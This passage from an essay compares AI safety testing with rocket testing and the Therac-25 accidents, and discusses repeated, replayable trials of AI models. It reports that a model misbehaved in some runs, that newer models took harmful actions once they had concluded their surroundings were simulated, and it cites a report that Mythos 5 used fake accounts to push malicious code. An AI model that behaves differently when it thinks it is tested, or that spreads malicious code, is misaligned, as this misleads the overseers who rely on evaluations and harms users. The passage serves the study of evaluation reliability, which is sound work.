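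The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, may be a closer precedent for software. Its designers replaced the hardware interlocks of earlier models with software, and programming errors then caused massive overdoses in six patients. As in the AI incidents, the people harmed were outsiders with no way to judge the machine.

### Tests that cost almost nothing

Rocket engineers had to learn from very few trials. The N1 flew four times, while AISI ran a single exercise 122 times. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 35, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, testers need about 24 runs for an even chance of seeing it at least once, which they can do in days without destroying anything.

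They can also repeat an accident. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record, changed the evidence and watched whether its actions changed. Stronger evidence that the targets were real had little effect until it was unambiguous. Korolev's engineers had only film recordings and wreckage, and could never rerun the last seconds of a flight with one valve set differently. Fly-fix-fly should therefore work better for software than it did for rockets, as long as the trials are isolated from everyone else.

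Simulated trials of AI models have a weakness that rocket tests did not, because a model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. In Anthropic's reconstruction, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody knows whether they would have held back on the real internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If awareness is the explanation, repeating the same exercise would not show how the models behave outside it.
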